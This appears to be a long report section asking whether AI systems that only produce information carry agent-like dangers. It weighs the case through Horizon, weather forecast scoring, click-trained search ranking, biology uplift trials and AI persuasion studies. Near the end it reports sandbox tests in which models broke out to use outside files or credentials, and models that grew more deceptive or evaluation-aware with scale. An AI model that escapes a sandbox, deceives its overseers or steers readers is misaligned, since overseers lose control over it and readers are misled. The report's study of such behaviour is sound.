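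*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions from more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traces most of them to a small number of sources. The most notable are the OECD and the textbook by Russell and Norvig, whose definition of an agent is broad enough to include a calculator. The paper also describes a debate during the drafting of the Act over whether to define AI broadly enough to include other software, or narrowly, by reference to specific techniques.

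In the end the Act narrows its definition with further conditions. An AI system must operate with some degree of autonomy, and it must *infer* from its input how to generate its outputs. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the definition, and inference does much of the work in them. They leave out basic data processing, in which software follows instructions that people have written out explicitly. Sorting a database is an example, and so is an ordinary spreadsheet. A program that totals a branch's transactions would fall outside the definition for the same reason. (The Act does take reach into account elsewhere, in its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.)

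So even a law that mentions effects on the world could not define AI by them. The Commission's line does not separate dangerous systems from safe ones, so borrowing it would not help a defender of the outputs-are-actions argument show that any system that infers and influences its readers carries the dangers of an agent. The line excludes systems that only add up figures, and Horizon shows that such a system can harm people.

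The guidelines' line between AI systems and other software doesn't follow agency either. They exclude programs that rely on classical heuristics (hand-written rules of thumb), and one of their examples is a chess program of the kind that acts in the purpose sense, choosing moves for their outcomes within the game. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails counts as an AI system, even though it chooses nothing for its outcome. This may be sensible for a law that has to decide which products come under which duties, but it gives the defender no reason to think that inference is what makes a system dangerous in the way agents are.

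### The reply that AI differs in kind

Machines and books with nothing like an agent in them can therefore have large effects through their readers, including bankruptcy, prison and organ failure. An error is enough to cause such harm, particularly when people with power over others refuse to consider that there might be one. These cases support the weak conclusion far better than a thought experiment could, but they don't support the strong one. "Dangerous like an agent" must mean more than "able to do grave harm", because Horizon did grave harm without being anything like an agent.

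The natural reply is that a powerful AI system differs in kind from an adding machine or a book, and there are good reasons to think so. Nobody could ask Horizon how to win over a jury. The truth about Horizon also came out, though slowly, because postmasters kept complaining, Members of Parliament took up their cause, and experts could examine Fujitsu's records of Horizon's faults. If an AI system reached its answers in ways nobody could follow, its critics might have nothing comparable to examine. A person who doubts an encyclopedia entry can ask its author to explain it, but nobody wrote the answers of a system that learned from data how to produce them.

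As it stands, though, the reply doesn't identify the difference, and the Horizon case rules out some obvious candidates. The difference can't be the seriousness of the harm, or simply that readers are unable to check the answer. Fraser noted that another fault, which affected cash deliveries, left no visible sign and had effects that looked exactly like human error. A postmaster faced with a shortfall like that was already in the position that people fear when they imagine relying on an AI system they don't understand.

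Having a fixed output does not distinguish a calculator from an AI system either. With its settings held constant and any random choice switched off, a language model will in principle return the same text every time it receives the same question. The same would be true of a program that predicted how each reader would react to several possible answers and displayed the one whose predicted reaction it scored highest. That program would be steering its readers, even though its output would follow from its input as strictly as Horizon's balance did.

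Unlike such a program, Horizon calculated the balance without estimating what the postmaster, the Post Office or a court would do with it. To show that an AI system differs from Horizon in this respect, one has to look at how it arrives at its answers or at what its developers rewarded during training. The effects alone will not settle the question, since a false balance and one chosen to manipulate people could send the same person to prison.

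A defender may rest the case on capability or reach instead, but would then have to explain why a system with more of either brings the dangers of an agent, and not merely more or worse errors than Horizon made. Calling the system "powerful" does not explain this. A more capable accounting system would have made fewer mistakes and put fewer innocent people in court, so without a further argument its power could as easily count in its favour.

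## Weather forecasts and search engines as counterexamples

Fujitsu changed Horizon when somebody found a fault, and encyclopedia editors revise an entry when they learn it is wrong. Weather services and search companies go further by continually scoring their outputs and adopting methods that improve the score. Over the years, this favours some kinds of output over others, even if nobody picks any single output for a purpose.

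For these two cases, we need to know what the score measures. A score that compares a forecast with the weather gives the forecaster no reason to think about the reader, but one that rises when readers respond in a certain way favours outputs that get that response.

### Quality and value

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good, and his terms are now standard in weather forecasting. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and the weather that follows. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that people get from using forecasts to make decisions.

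If a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and publishes that figure, the forecast is consistent. One day's weather can't show its quality, but over a few years it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days that get this forecast. The forecast has value for a farmer who reads it and brings the hay in early. If every farmer in the district had brought in their hay the day before, the forecast would have the same quality but much less value.

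A forecast's quality can be measured by comparing it with the observed weather, without knowing whether anyone read it. But this comparison can't measure the forecast's value, which depends on what readers do.

Scoring on quality also discourages a forecaster from shading the figure. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so a lower score is better. Take a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5 per cent. Publishing 0.05 gives an expected score of

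0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

Publishing 0.20 instead gives

0.95 × 0.20² + 0.05 × 0.80² = 0.07,

which is worse. Whatever the forecaster believes, publishing that belief gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. The reasoning assumes that the forecast doesn't alter the outcome, which is safe for rain but not for a bank run.

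AI forecasting models learn from the same kind of comparison. They take the state of the atmosphere and predict its state a few hours later, and training adjusts them to shrink the gap between their predictions and a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and in July it added an ensemble version, which produces many possible forecasts at once. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced its own AI models that December. The European ensemble trains on the continuous ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score for quantities such as temperature. This score penalizes predictions that lie far from what happened and ensembles whose members are too alike or too scattered.

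Developers decide how much each variable counts toward a forecast's score, and they tend to give extra weight to those that matter to people, such as the temperature near the ground. This involves a judgement about usefulness, but the score for a given day doesn't depend on whether anyone saw the forecast or how they responded to it.

### Forecasts and deaths

Weather forecasts still matter to their readers. In *Fatal Errors*, an economics working paper, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) estimated how the accuracy of routine temperature forecasts affects deaths in the United States. They combined records of every reported death in the continental states from 2005 to 2017 with the National Weather Service's day-ahead forecasts and the temperatures that followed.

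Shrader and colleagues found that forecasts that were too mild raised mortality, while forecasts that were too extreme did not lower it, so more accurate forecasts would save lives. Suppose that on a day of 38 degrees a town would have ten deaths after an accurate forecast. A forecast four degrees too low leaves people unprepared, and four more die. A forecast four degrees too high still leaves ten deaths. If the two errors are equally common, the town averages twelve deaths on such days instead of ten. Accuracy would make no difference to the average if the high forecast instead made people careful enough to prevent four deaths.

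On this basis they estimate that halving the typical size of forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year. The figure depends on their statistical model, since nobody has halved the errors. They support it with evidence that people change their electricity use and how they spend their time in response to forecasts. After allowing for the trouble people take to act on forecasts, they estimate the benefit of halving the errors at about $2.1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the value they put on the lives saved.

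The result bears on whether a forecaster who cared about readers would have to distort the forecast. If forecasts that are too extreme don't reduce deaths, the National Weather Service, whose stated mission includes protecting life, would gain nothing by exaggerating the heat to make people take it seriously. A forecaster rewarded for lives saved would then have little reason to publish different temperatures from one rewarded for accuracy. The finding covers ordinary temperature forecasts a day ahead. It might not carry over to tornado warnings, where a missed warning can do far more harm than a false one.

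### Overstated chances of rain

Commercial forecasters also want to keep their viewers. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) copied The Weather Channel's forecast chances of rain from its website every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They compared about 169,000 of these forecasts, for 42 American locations, with hourly rainfall records.

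Forecasts for the next few days were about right when they gave a chance of rain between 40 and 90 per cent, but the low ones were not. The Weather Channel published a same-day chance of rain of 20 per cent 4,930 times. It rained about 270 of those times, or 5.5 per cent, when a correct forecast would have meant rain about 990 times.

Bickel and Kim suggest that the forecasters' software may be responsible. The forecasters edited the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the percentages, and a program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The company counted anything up to 29 per cent as a dry forecast, and the program seems to have treated all the dry percentages as nearly equivalent, so it could leave a figure at 20 when 5 would have been right. The forecasters' edits improved the forecasts overall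 but introduced this bias at the low end.

The journalist and forecaster Nate Silver gave another explanation in a newspaper article, *The weatherman is not a moron*, which the climate scientist Judith Curry (2012) reposted. Viewers don't mind when a forecast of rain turns into a fine day, but they blame the forecaster when unexpected rain spoils a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, told Silver that it would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts were unbiased. Rose also explained the company's procedures to Bickel and Kim. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has little reason to hurry to fix a fault that its viewers like.

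The extra 15 percentage points were an error if the software was the whole cause, but a mild case of steering if the company kept them because viewers preferred them. Viewers could not tell which it was from the forecast on screen. The figure also fails Murphy's first test if the forecaster believed 5 per cent and published 20.

Shading a forecast takes a decision away from the reader, even when it looks kind. Suppose one commuter thinks getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day. That commuter should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. If the forecaster reports 20 per cent when the true chance is 5, the commuter carries it when it isn't worth it. A neighbour in an expensive suit might want the umbrella at 3 per cent. Both can decide for themselves if the figure is honest, while a padded figure serves only people whose preferences match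 the forecaster's guess.

Bickel and Kim were able to detect the overstatement because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. They needed only a public website, government rainfall records and a spreadsheet. Bickel, Floehr and Kim later scored almost 13 million rain forecasts from the National Weather Service and two private companies over two years in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011).

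### What search engines rank by

No such record exists for search results. A search engine has to rank pages by relevance, which no instrument can measure because it depends on what the person searching wanted.

Early search engines estimated a page's relevance by looking for the words of the query in it. Google also counted links, on the reasoning that a page many others link to is more likely to be worth reading. Companies also pay people to rate results by written guidelines, and they use the ratings to check whether a change has helped. Ranking judged this way resembles a forecaster's quality score, with human judges in place of a rain gauge, and it doesn't depend on what a particular searcher does with the results.

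Google ranks search results partly by how users respond to them. The best public evidence of how it does this comes from *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case in which a federal court held in 2024 that the company had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the court's later opinion on remedies, which says that Google records each query together with the user's response, including which link the user clicks, how long they hover over a link, and whether and how quickly they come back from a page. The court called these data the raw material that Google uses to improve its search services. Navboost, one of Google's ranking systems, trains on 13 months of them, which is more than the rival search engine Bing would collect in 17 years.

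If a thousand people search for why their boilers are losing pressure, and most click the first result, return within a few seconds, then click the fourth and don't come back, a search engine trained on this behaviour will tend to move the fourth page up. Nobody has to judge whether the page's advice is sound. Very often it is, which is why the method works so well. But a page that satisfied people with false reassurance would produce the same clicks.

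Clicks also depend partly on the ranking itself. Suppose two pages are equally useful, and the engine lists one first and the other second. The first might get 30 clicks per hundred searches and the second 15, because fewer people look that far down. A system that took these clicks at face value would rate the first page twice as good and keep it on top, and the next month's clicks would seem to confirm the rating. Engineers can correct for this by estimating how many searchers look at each result. If they estimate 60 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second, they can divide the clicks by these shares and get 50 per cent for both pages. They need this correction because the data record what people do after reading Google's own output. A weather model's training data contain nothing comparable, since yesterday's forecast of rain did not help to produce the rain.

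A search company could reply that it treats a click only as evidence of relevance, as a doctor treats a thermometer reading as evidence of fever. Its engineers may well think of it that way, but training still rewards the order of results that gets clicks, and the system will favour that order even when another would be more useful. The reply is stronger as a point about degree, because Google combines behaviour with many other signals, including its raters' judgements, and these limit how far a merely clickable page can rise.

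By this report's definition, search ranking already involves some optimization over downstream effects, because a click is something a reader does after receiving the output, usually within seconds.

### Experiments on the order of results

The order of search results may also have effects that nobody trains for. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether result order can change how people intend to vote, using five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The Indian experiment took place during the 2014 national election, with eligible voters.

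Epstein's group has reused the same basic design many times. Participants read a short description of each candidate and state a preference. They then spend up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offers 30 real web pages, six to a screen. The researchers randomly assign participants to one of three groups. One group sees the pages that favour the first candidate first, another sees the same pages in reverse order, and the third sees them in a mixed order. Afterwards everyone states a preference again.

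Epstein and Robertson reported that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. They also found they could disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

These percentages are easy to misread. In *Watching the watchers*, a critique of the study for AlgorithmWatch, Zweig notes that Epstein has spoken in articles and interviews of shifting "as many as 80%" of voters in some groups. Such figures measure the percentage increase in the number of people who choose the favoured side. Epstein and Li (2024) replicated the study on topics other than elections in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* In their experiment on whether AI is useful or dangerous, 124 of the 246 people in the two biased groups chose the favoured view before searching, and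 155 did afterwards. That is an increase of 25 per cent, but a net change of 31 people, or about one participant in eight. The measure can be very high in a small subgroup. If 20 people begin evenly divided and eight switch to the favoured side, the shift is 80 per cent.

One in eight would still be a lot in a close election. Epstein and Li found increases of 30.9 per cent on fracking and 17.8 per cent on whether people are born gay. However, they had screened out everyone with strong opinions on the topic, and they measured views only once, straight after the search. The rankings were also more lopsided than a search engine would probably produce by accident, with every page sorted from one extreme to the other. In the AI experiment, 38 per cent of people in the biased groups noticed the bias. The experiments show that the order of results can sway people who haven't made up their minds,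 but it is much less certain how many real votes it changes.

The finding has held up in further work by Epstein and his collaborators. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 3,600 people in 39 countries in which the shift was 39.0 per cent, close to the 37.1 per cent in a comparable earlier experiment. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22.1 per cent, a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8 per cent, and only alternating the results between the two sides removed it.

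In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), a preregistered study by a separate group, Tim Draws and colleagues gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics a balanced set of search results, ranked with different degrees of bias. But opinions changed by about the same amount whatever the ranking. Further analysis suggested that people moved toward whichever view was more common among the pages they opened. If so, order matters mainly when it determines what people read, as a strong enough bias over five screens of results would.

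These researchers biased the rankings themselves, and none of them showed that a search company ranks pages in order to change votes. If a company did the same, its staff would be using the search engine to steer voters. But if an ordinary ranking trained on clicks happened to favour one candidate, any votes it shifted would be a side effect of optimising for clicks. Epstein and Li also worry about the second possibility, and conclude that search algorithms will alter people's opinions "even without human interference".

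### When the search engine writes the answer

A list of links leaves the reader to choose between pages by different authors. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the list, and many readers stop there. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search page included an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits and a link inside the summary on about 1 per cent. Without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15 per cent of visits. The comparison wasn't randomized, and Google may show summaries more often for questions that need little further reading, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

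Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) had studied an earlier form of this in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. They ran three experiments with 1,736 Americans who had read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Some then got a single answer to a question, either in a box above the search results or spoken by a voice assistant, and the researchers reported that such answers also shift opinions and votes. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, published in 2025, builds on the group's finding that the effects of repeated exposure to similarly biased content add up, at least on simulated versions of Google, X and Alexa. The experimenters biased the answers on purpose, so this work concerns how far people follow a single answer and tells us little about what real AI summaries contain.

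The AI-written answer also depends on past searchers' behaviour, which helps determine the pages the model receives before writing. According to the court's 2025 opinion in the Google case, Google supplies its Gemini models with web pages through a fast, abridged form of search. That search uses signals from a ranking model trained on search logs and raters' scores.

The sentences in the summary are new. No editor approved them, as one would approve an encyclopedia entry, and the next person who asks may get different ones. Clicks also become a poorer guide to quality, since readers may leave without clicking whether they are satisfied or have given up. A company that wants to know whether its summaries are good will have to look at other reader responses, such as a follow-up question or a return the next day. These measure accuracy less directly than a rating by someone who had checked the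 answer.

### Which of the four cases remain

Calculators and encyclopedias are still good examples for the proves-too-much objection. A temperature forecast scored against thermometers may be a better one, because its effects are so large. If Shrader and colleagues are right, thousands of deaths a year depend on its accuracy, yet its score doesn't depend on how people respond to it. A forecast that exaggerates the chance of rain to please viewers is a weaker example.

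Search ranking is the weakest of the four counterexamples. A ranking system trained on clicks is something like the chess program in the earlier section, which chooses moves for their outcomes but only within the game. Here the game consists of queries, links and clicks. If the reader goes on to repair a boiler or change a vote, that affects the system's training only through further clicks. Someone could reasonably argue from this that search lacks the dangers of an agent, but the objection was supposed to start from a premise nobody would dispute. A defender of the outputs-are-actions argument can deny that search engines are harmless without seeming absurd, so the premise is weaker than "calculators are harmless".

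This barely weakens the objection to the strong conclusion, which the calculator alone still refutes. But it helps a defender who wants to repair the argument by adding a condition about reader response. Such a condition excludes the calculator, the encyclopedia and the accuracy-scored forecast for a reason other than familiarity, and it includes search, which people already had reason to worry about. Companies have trained search rankings on reader behaviour for many years, and the results include clickbait and perhaps some shifted votes, but nothing much like a machine pursuing its own plans. The defender therefore has to accept either that the danger requires more than training on reader response, or that search engines pose it in a very mild form.

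## The reply that danger requires capability

Many people reply to the calculator example that a calculator is safe because it can do so little. The worry about information-only AI, they say, is about systems that could work out almost anything, including how to make a weapon or how to persuade someone to use one. A defender could repair the outputs-are-actions argument by restricting it to highly capable systems.

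We have to ask what a system is capable of, though, before we call it highly capable. It may be very fast or accurate in a single domain, or cover a huge range of subjects. It may produce answers that its readers can't check. It may also be good at predicting how readers will react and at changing their minds.

These abilities often come separately. An encyclopedia covers more subjects than anyone could master, but it can't do arithmetic. Horizon did little more than add and subtract, yet postmasters couldn't check some of its balances.

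### Better than any person at one thing

A cheap calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person. Chess engines have been stronger than human champions for about twenty years. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold use a protein's sequence of building blocks to predict its folded shape, which can take months to establish in a laboratory. All of these are superhuman, but hardly anyone fears them the way they fear agents. If superhuman performance in one domain counts as high capability, the repaired argument still implies that the calculator is dangerous.

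Improving performance doesn't help either. Even if a chess engine were a million times stronger, its model of the opponent would still contain only legal moves.

Narrow performance can matter a great deal, though, when it has uses outside its own domain. Some widely used encryption is secure only because nobody can quickly find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. A calculator that could find them would still only do arithmetic, but a thief could use it to read other people's secrets. The calculator would be dangerous without being any more like an agent than an ordinary one.

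Biology has an example of a narrow system with consequential outputs. Ozkan (2026) reports in *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed whole viruses using two models called Evo, which predict genetic sequences much as a language model predicts words. The viruses infect bacteria and cannot infect people. The team made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*, one of the 16 included a protein from a distantly related virus, a swap that human engineers had tried and failed to make.

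Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risks of an AI agent, including restricting its knowledge to one domain and limiting its range of actions and how far ahead it can plan. This makes sense for the danger they have in mind, a system that pursues its own goals against the wishes of the people running it. A model that has learned only about genomes can't plan around its operators, because it has no information about them.

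Narrowing a system's abilities does much less to prevent misuse. As the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out, a fairly lightweight model trained on the right biological data can design viruses like these, or toxins. The remaining domain also matters, since a system good only at persuading people would be very narrow but could still be dangerous.

### Answers that readers take on faith

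Yudkowsky argued that an oracle's users would have to take many of its answers on faith, such as a chess move from Deep Blue or a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. A defender could say that the capability that matters is the ability to give answers users can't check. Users don't have to trust a calculator, because they can check its answers by hand.

But an answer can be very hard to find and easy to check. Yudkowsky says it took about thirty years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube. A child can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube. Checking that no position needs more than 20 moves is harder, because the claim covers every position.

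The chess and protein examples fall somewhere between. A player who can't follow Deep Blue's reasons can still play its move, see who wins, and after enough games have a good idea of whether to trust it. For the protein, biologists could now run the sequence through a structure predictor, which nobody could do with much confidence in 2012. They would then be trusting the predictor, but other scientists have compared its past predictions with measured structures. They would still need trials to find out whether the protein cures cancer. OpenAI similarly observes that researchers can rigorously check ideas in mathematics without physical experiments, while most advances in biology depend on the laboratory.

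People who accept a system's answers without checking them therefore mostly rely on its past accuracy. That is a reasonable defence against error if the new question resembles the old ones, but a poor defence against steering, because a system that chose its answers for their effects could be accurate for years and then mislead its readers on the one question where misleading them mattered. Uncheckable answers make steering harder to catch, but they don't cause it, and the postmasters' experience shows that they can do plenty of harm without it.

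### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether an information-only system helps people do something dangerous comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory but received only safety training and some general advice on using AI. A random half could use the internet without AI. The rest could also use the leading language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

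The participants worked on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The rest of the results look a little better for AI. In the group that had it, 69 per cent grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55 per cent of the group that didn't. The AI group also generally got further through each procedure before giving up or running out of time. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The estimate's uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a value of 0.74 would mean that AI made success less likely.

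AI may still have helped despite this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The result does make a very large effect from those models unlikely.

The same generation of models had done very well on written tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives results for one such test, on which experts averaged 22 per cent, novices using AI 28 per cent, and the latest models on their own 55 to 61 per cent. The novices had older models, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them, but much of what a model can do is evidently lost when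 a novice uses it. Less is lost on biology tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

One explanation for the laboratory result is that novices lack hands-on skill, which text cannot supply. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

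A novice who can't check an AI's answers will follow its bad advice as well as its good advice, and in 2025 that gave some protection against misuse. This protection shrinks as the advice improves.

### How developers classify their models

The companies that make these models had already tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that the models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. The trial doesn't contradict them, because Hong and colleagues measured how much particular models helped particular people, while the companies were asking whether they could rule out serious help from current and upcoming models.

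Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged that it did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's account of an exercise with expert teams. In the part about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders thought reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but fairly complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed it.

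Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a rival model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. This evidence is thin because the test had few participants, one of them a large outlier, and involved no laboratory work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

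Nobody yet knows how a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would turn out. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI.

### A trial against champion debaters

AI has done much better at persuasion, the capability that comes closest to steering. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 15 minutes with a human persuader or a language model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

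The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, got paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the language models shifted them a further 4.6 points. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they did not significantly improve.

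In the fourth experiment, people who had earned a £1 bonus talked to a language model or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give some of the bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the model raised an extra 21.3 pence.

The evidence suggests that the models won because they wrote faster, not because they read their audience better. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and pace, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed models also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's views shifted. The number of *accurate*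 claims correlated less closely. Participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, so their sense that a partner had lied to them had almost no connection with how much of the partner's writing was wrong.

These effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the shift produced by the models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers reading text from strangers, with at most a pound at stake, so the result may not carry over to a vote or to advice from someone they know. Still, in these conditions the models were more persuasive than highly skilled human persuaders.

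### What the capability is for

Capability explains much of the danger of misuse. A system that can design a working toxin, or give correct instructions for making one, is more dangerous than a system that can't.

However, such a system is dangerous because of the content of its answers. If someone printed out its correct instructions for making a weapon and left them in a library, they would be as useful to a poisoner as the same words on a screen, whether or not producing them counted as an action. A defender could fairly reply that a system that answers follow-up questions and corrects a novice's mistakes as they happen is more dangerous than any book. But it is more dangerous because it supplies more of the right content at the right moment, as a corrupt chemist answering letters would.

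Developers' safeguards against misuse also depend on content. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. The widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to another model, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos, which has looser limits. Every answer from either version is equally an "action", so Anthropic has to decide which ones to block by looking at what they contain and who is asking. In September 2026, according to CBS News's *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Scientists can do more with a correct answer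 than the novices in the Boston trial could.

Misuse of a highly capable system could kill a great many people. This possibility strongly supports the weak conclusion that producing only information doesn't guarantee safety. But it gives no reason to think that the system poses the dangers of an agent, because the person misusing it supplies the purpose.

Steering needs a purpose in the system, and high capability doesn't supply one. Hackenburg and colleagues' models had an aim because the researchers gave them one, instructing them to change people's minds or to raise money for a named charity. One of the persuaders was ChatGPT-4o, and the same model also ran the neutral chats that served as the baseline. Its ability to persuade was the same in both roles, and only its instructions and the subject differed. (The change of subject leaves something open. If a flood of factual claims is what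 moves people, then a model that simply answered questions about a policy at length might shift opinions without anyone wanting it to. That would be an effect of its answers, as with Wikipedia's effect on chemists, and no evidence that the model had chosen them to persuade.)

The same goes for the three pillars of agency described earlier, two of which are intelligence and goal-directedness. Adding intelligence to a system with no goal-directedness gives a better calculator, or a better encyclopedia that can also do calculations.

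### Whether capability and aim stay separate

The defender's best answer is that capability can be separated from aims in calculators, but may not be in enormously capable systems. Such a system may be hard to build without aims, even though it is easy to imagine.

Yudkowsky's use of the Rubik's Cube supports this. People found the 20-move result by doing years of mathematics and writing new programs, and he argues that a planner that outperformed humanity would likewise have to be able to do original research and write its own code. It could not search every possibility, so its answer to a hard problem would never be the one perfect answer. The answer would depend on both the goal its designers specified and which solutions its search could easily produce. On this view, strong planning requires a powerful selection process inside the system, even if the system can only display the result.

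This is a good argument that a strong planner acts in the selection sense. It doesn't yet show that the planner selects answers for their effect on the reader, since a cube solver compares sequences of turns and has no representation of the person holding the cube. The argument comes closer to showing this for planners that cover broader subjects. Someone who asks how to turn round a failing company is asking about people, and a system that plans well for people must predict how they respond to what they read. The reader may be one of those people. Breadth matters here because it brings the reader into the system's model, which has little to do with how much the system knows about chemistry or chess.

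There is also some evidence from training. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which current AI systems became more prone to misaligned and deceptive behaviour as developers trained them with more computing power. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its safety case that relevant "capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". If this is right, a developer who tested a modest system and found no aims would have only limited evidence about its successor.

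Other results suggest the opposite. Anthropic ran several of its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer. Most of the tasks could not be solved without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and the more capable Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. These models were working as agents, so the figures are only indirect evidence about information-only systems. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier models did, so its good behaviour is harder to interpret. Even so, a system can evidently become more capable while becoming less inclined to do something its developers have tried to train out of it.

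Bengio and colleagues don't think the link between capability and bad aims holds for every kind of system. They expect their own design, Scientist AI, to become safer with more computing power, because its training rewards a single correct probability for each question and extra computation brings it closer to that answer. This hasn't been tested, but the disagreement over capability then comes down to training, because more computing power makes a system better at whatever its training rewards. If the reward is accuracy, as with a weather model, there is no obvious reason for a stronger system to try to influence its readers. A system trained on its users' approval, however, gets better at pleasing them.

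## The reply that danger requires optimization over downstream effects

A calculator's answer depends on what the user enters, but the answers of a system trained on approval also depend on how people react to them. A defender of the outputs-are-actions argument can therefore say that an information-only system carries the dangers of an agent when the system, or its training, selects outputs for what they cause after people read them.

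Writing the condition as a formula makes it easier to test. A calculator returns

*o* = *f*(*x*),

where *x* is the input, *o* is the output and *f* is a fixed rule such as multiplication. A system that optimizes over downstream effects returns

the output *o* that maximizes E[*U*(*W*) given *x* and do(*o*)].

*W* is the state of the world after someone receives the output. *U* assigns each possible state a number, which is higher for states that the system's design or training favours. E is the expected value, the average of *U* over the possible states, weighted by how likely each one is. The system returns the output with the highest expected value.

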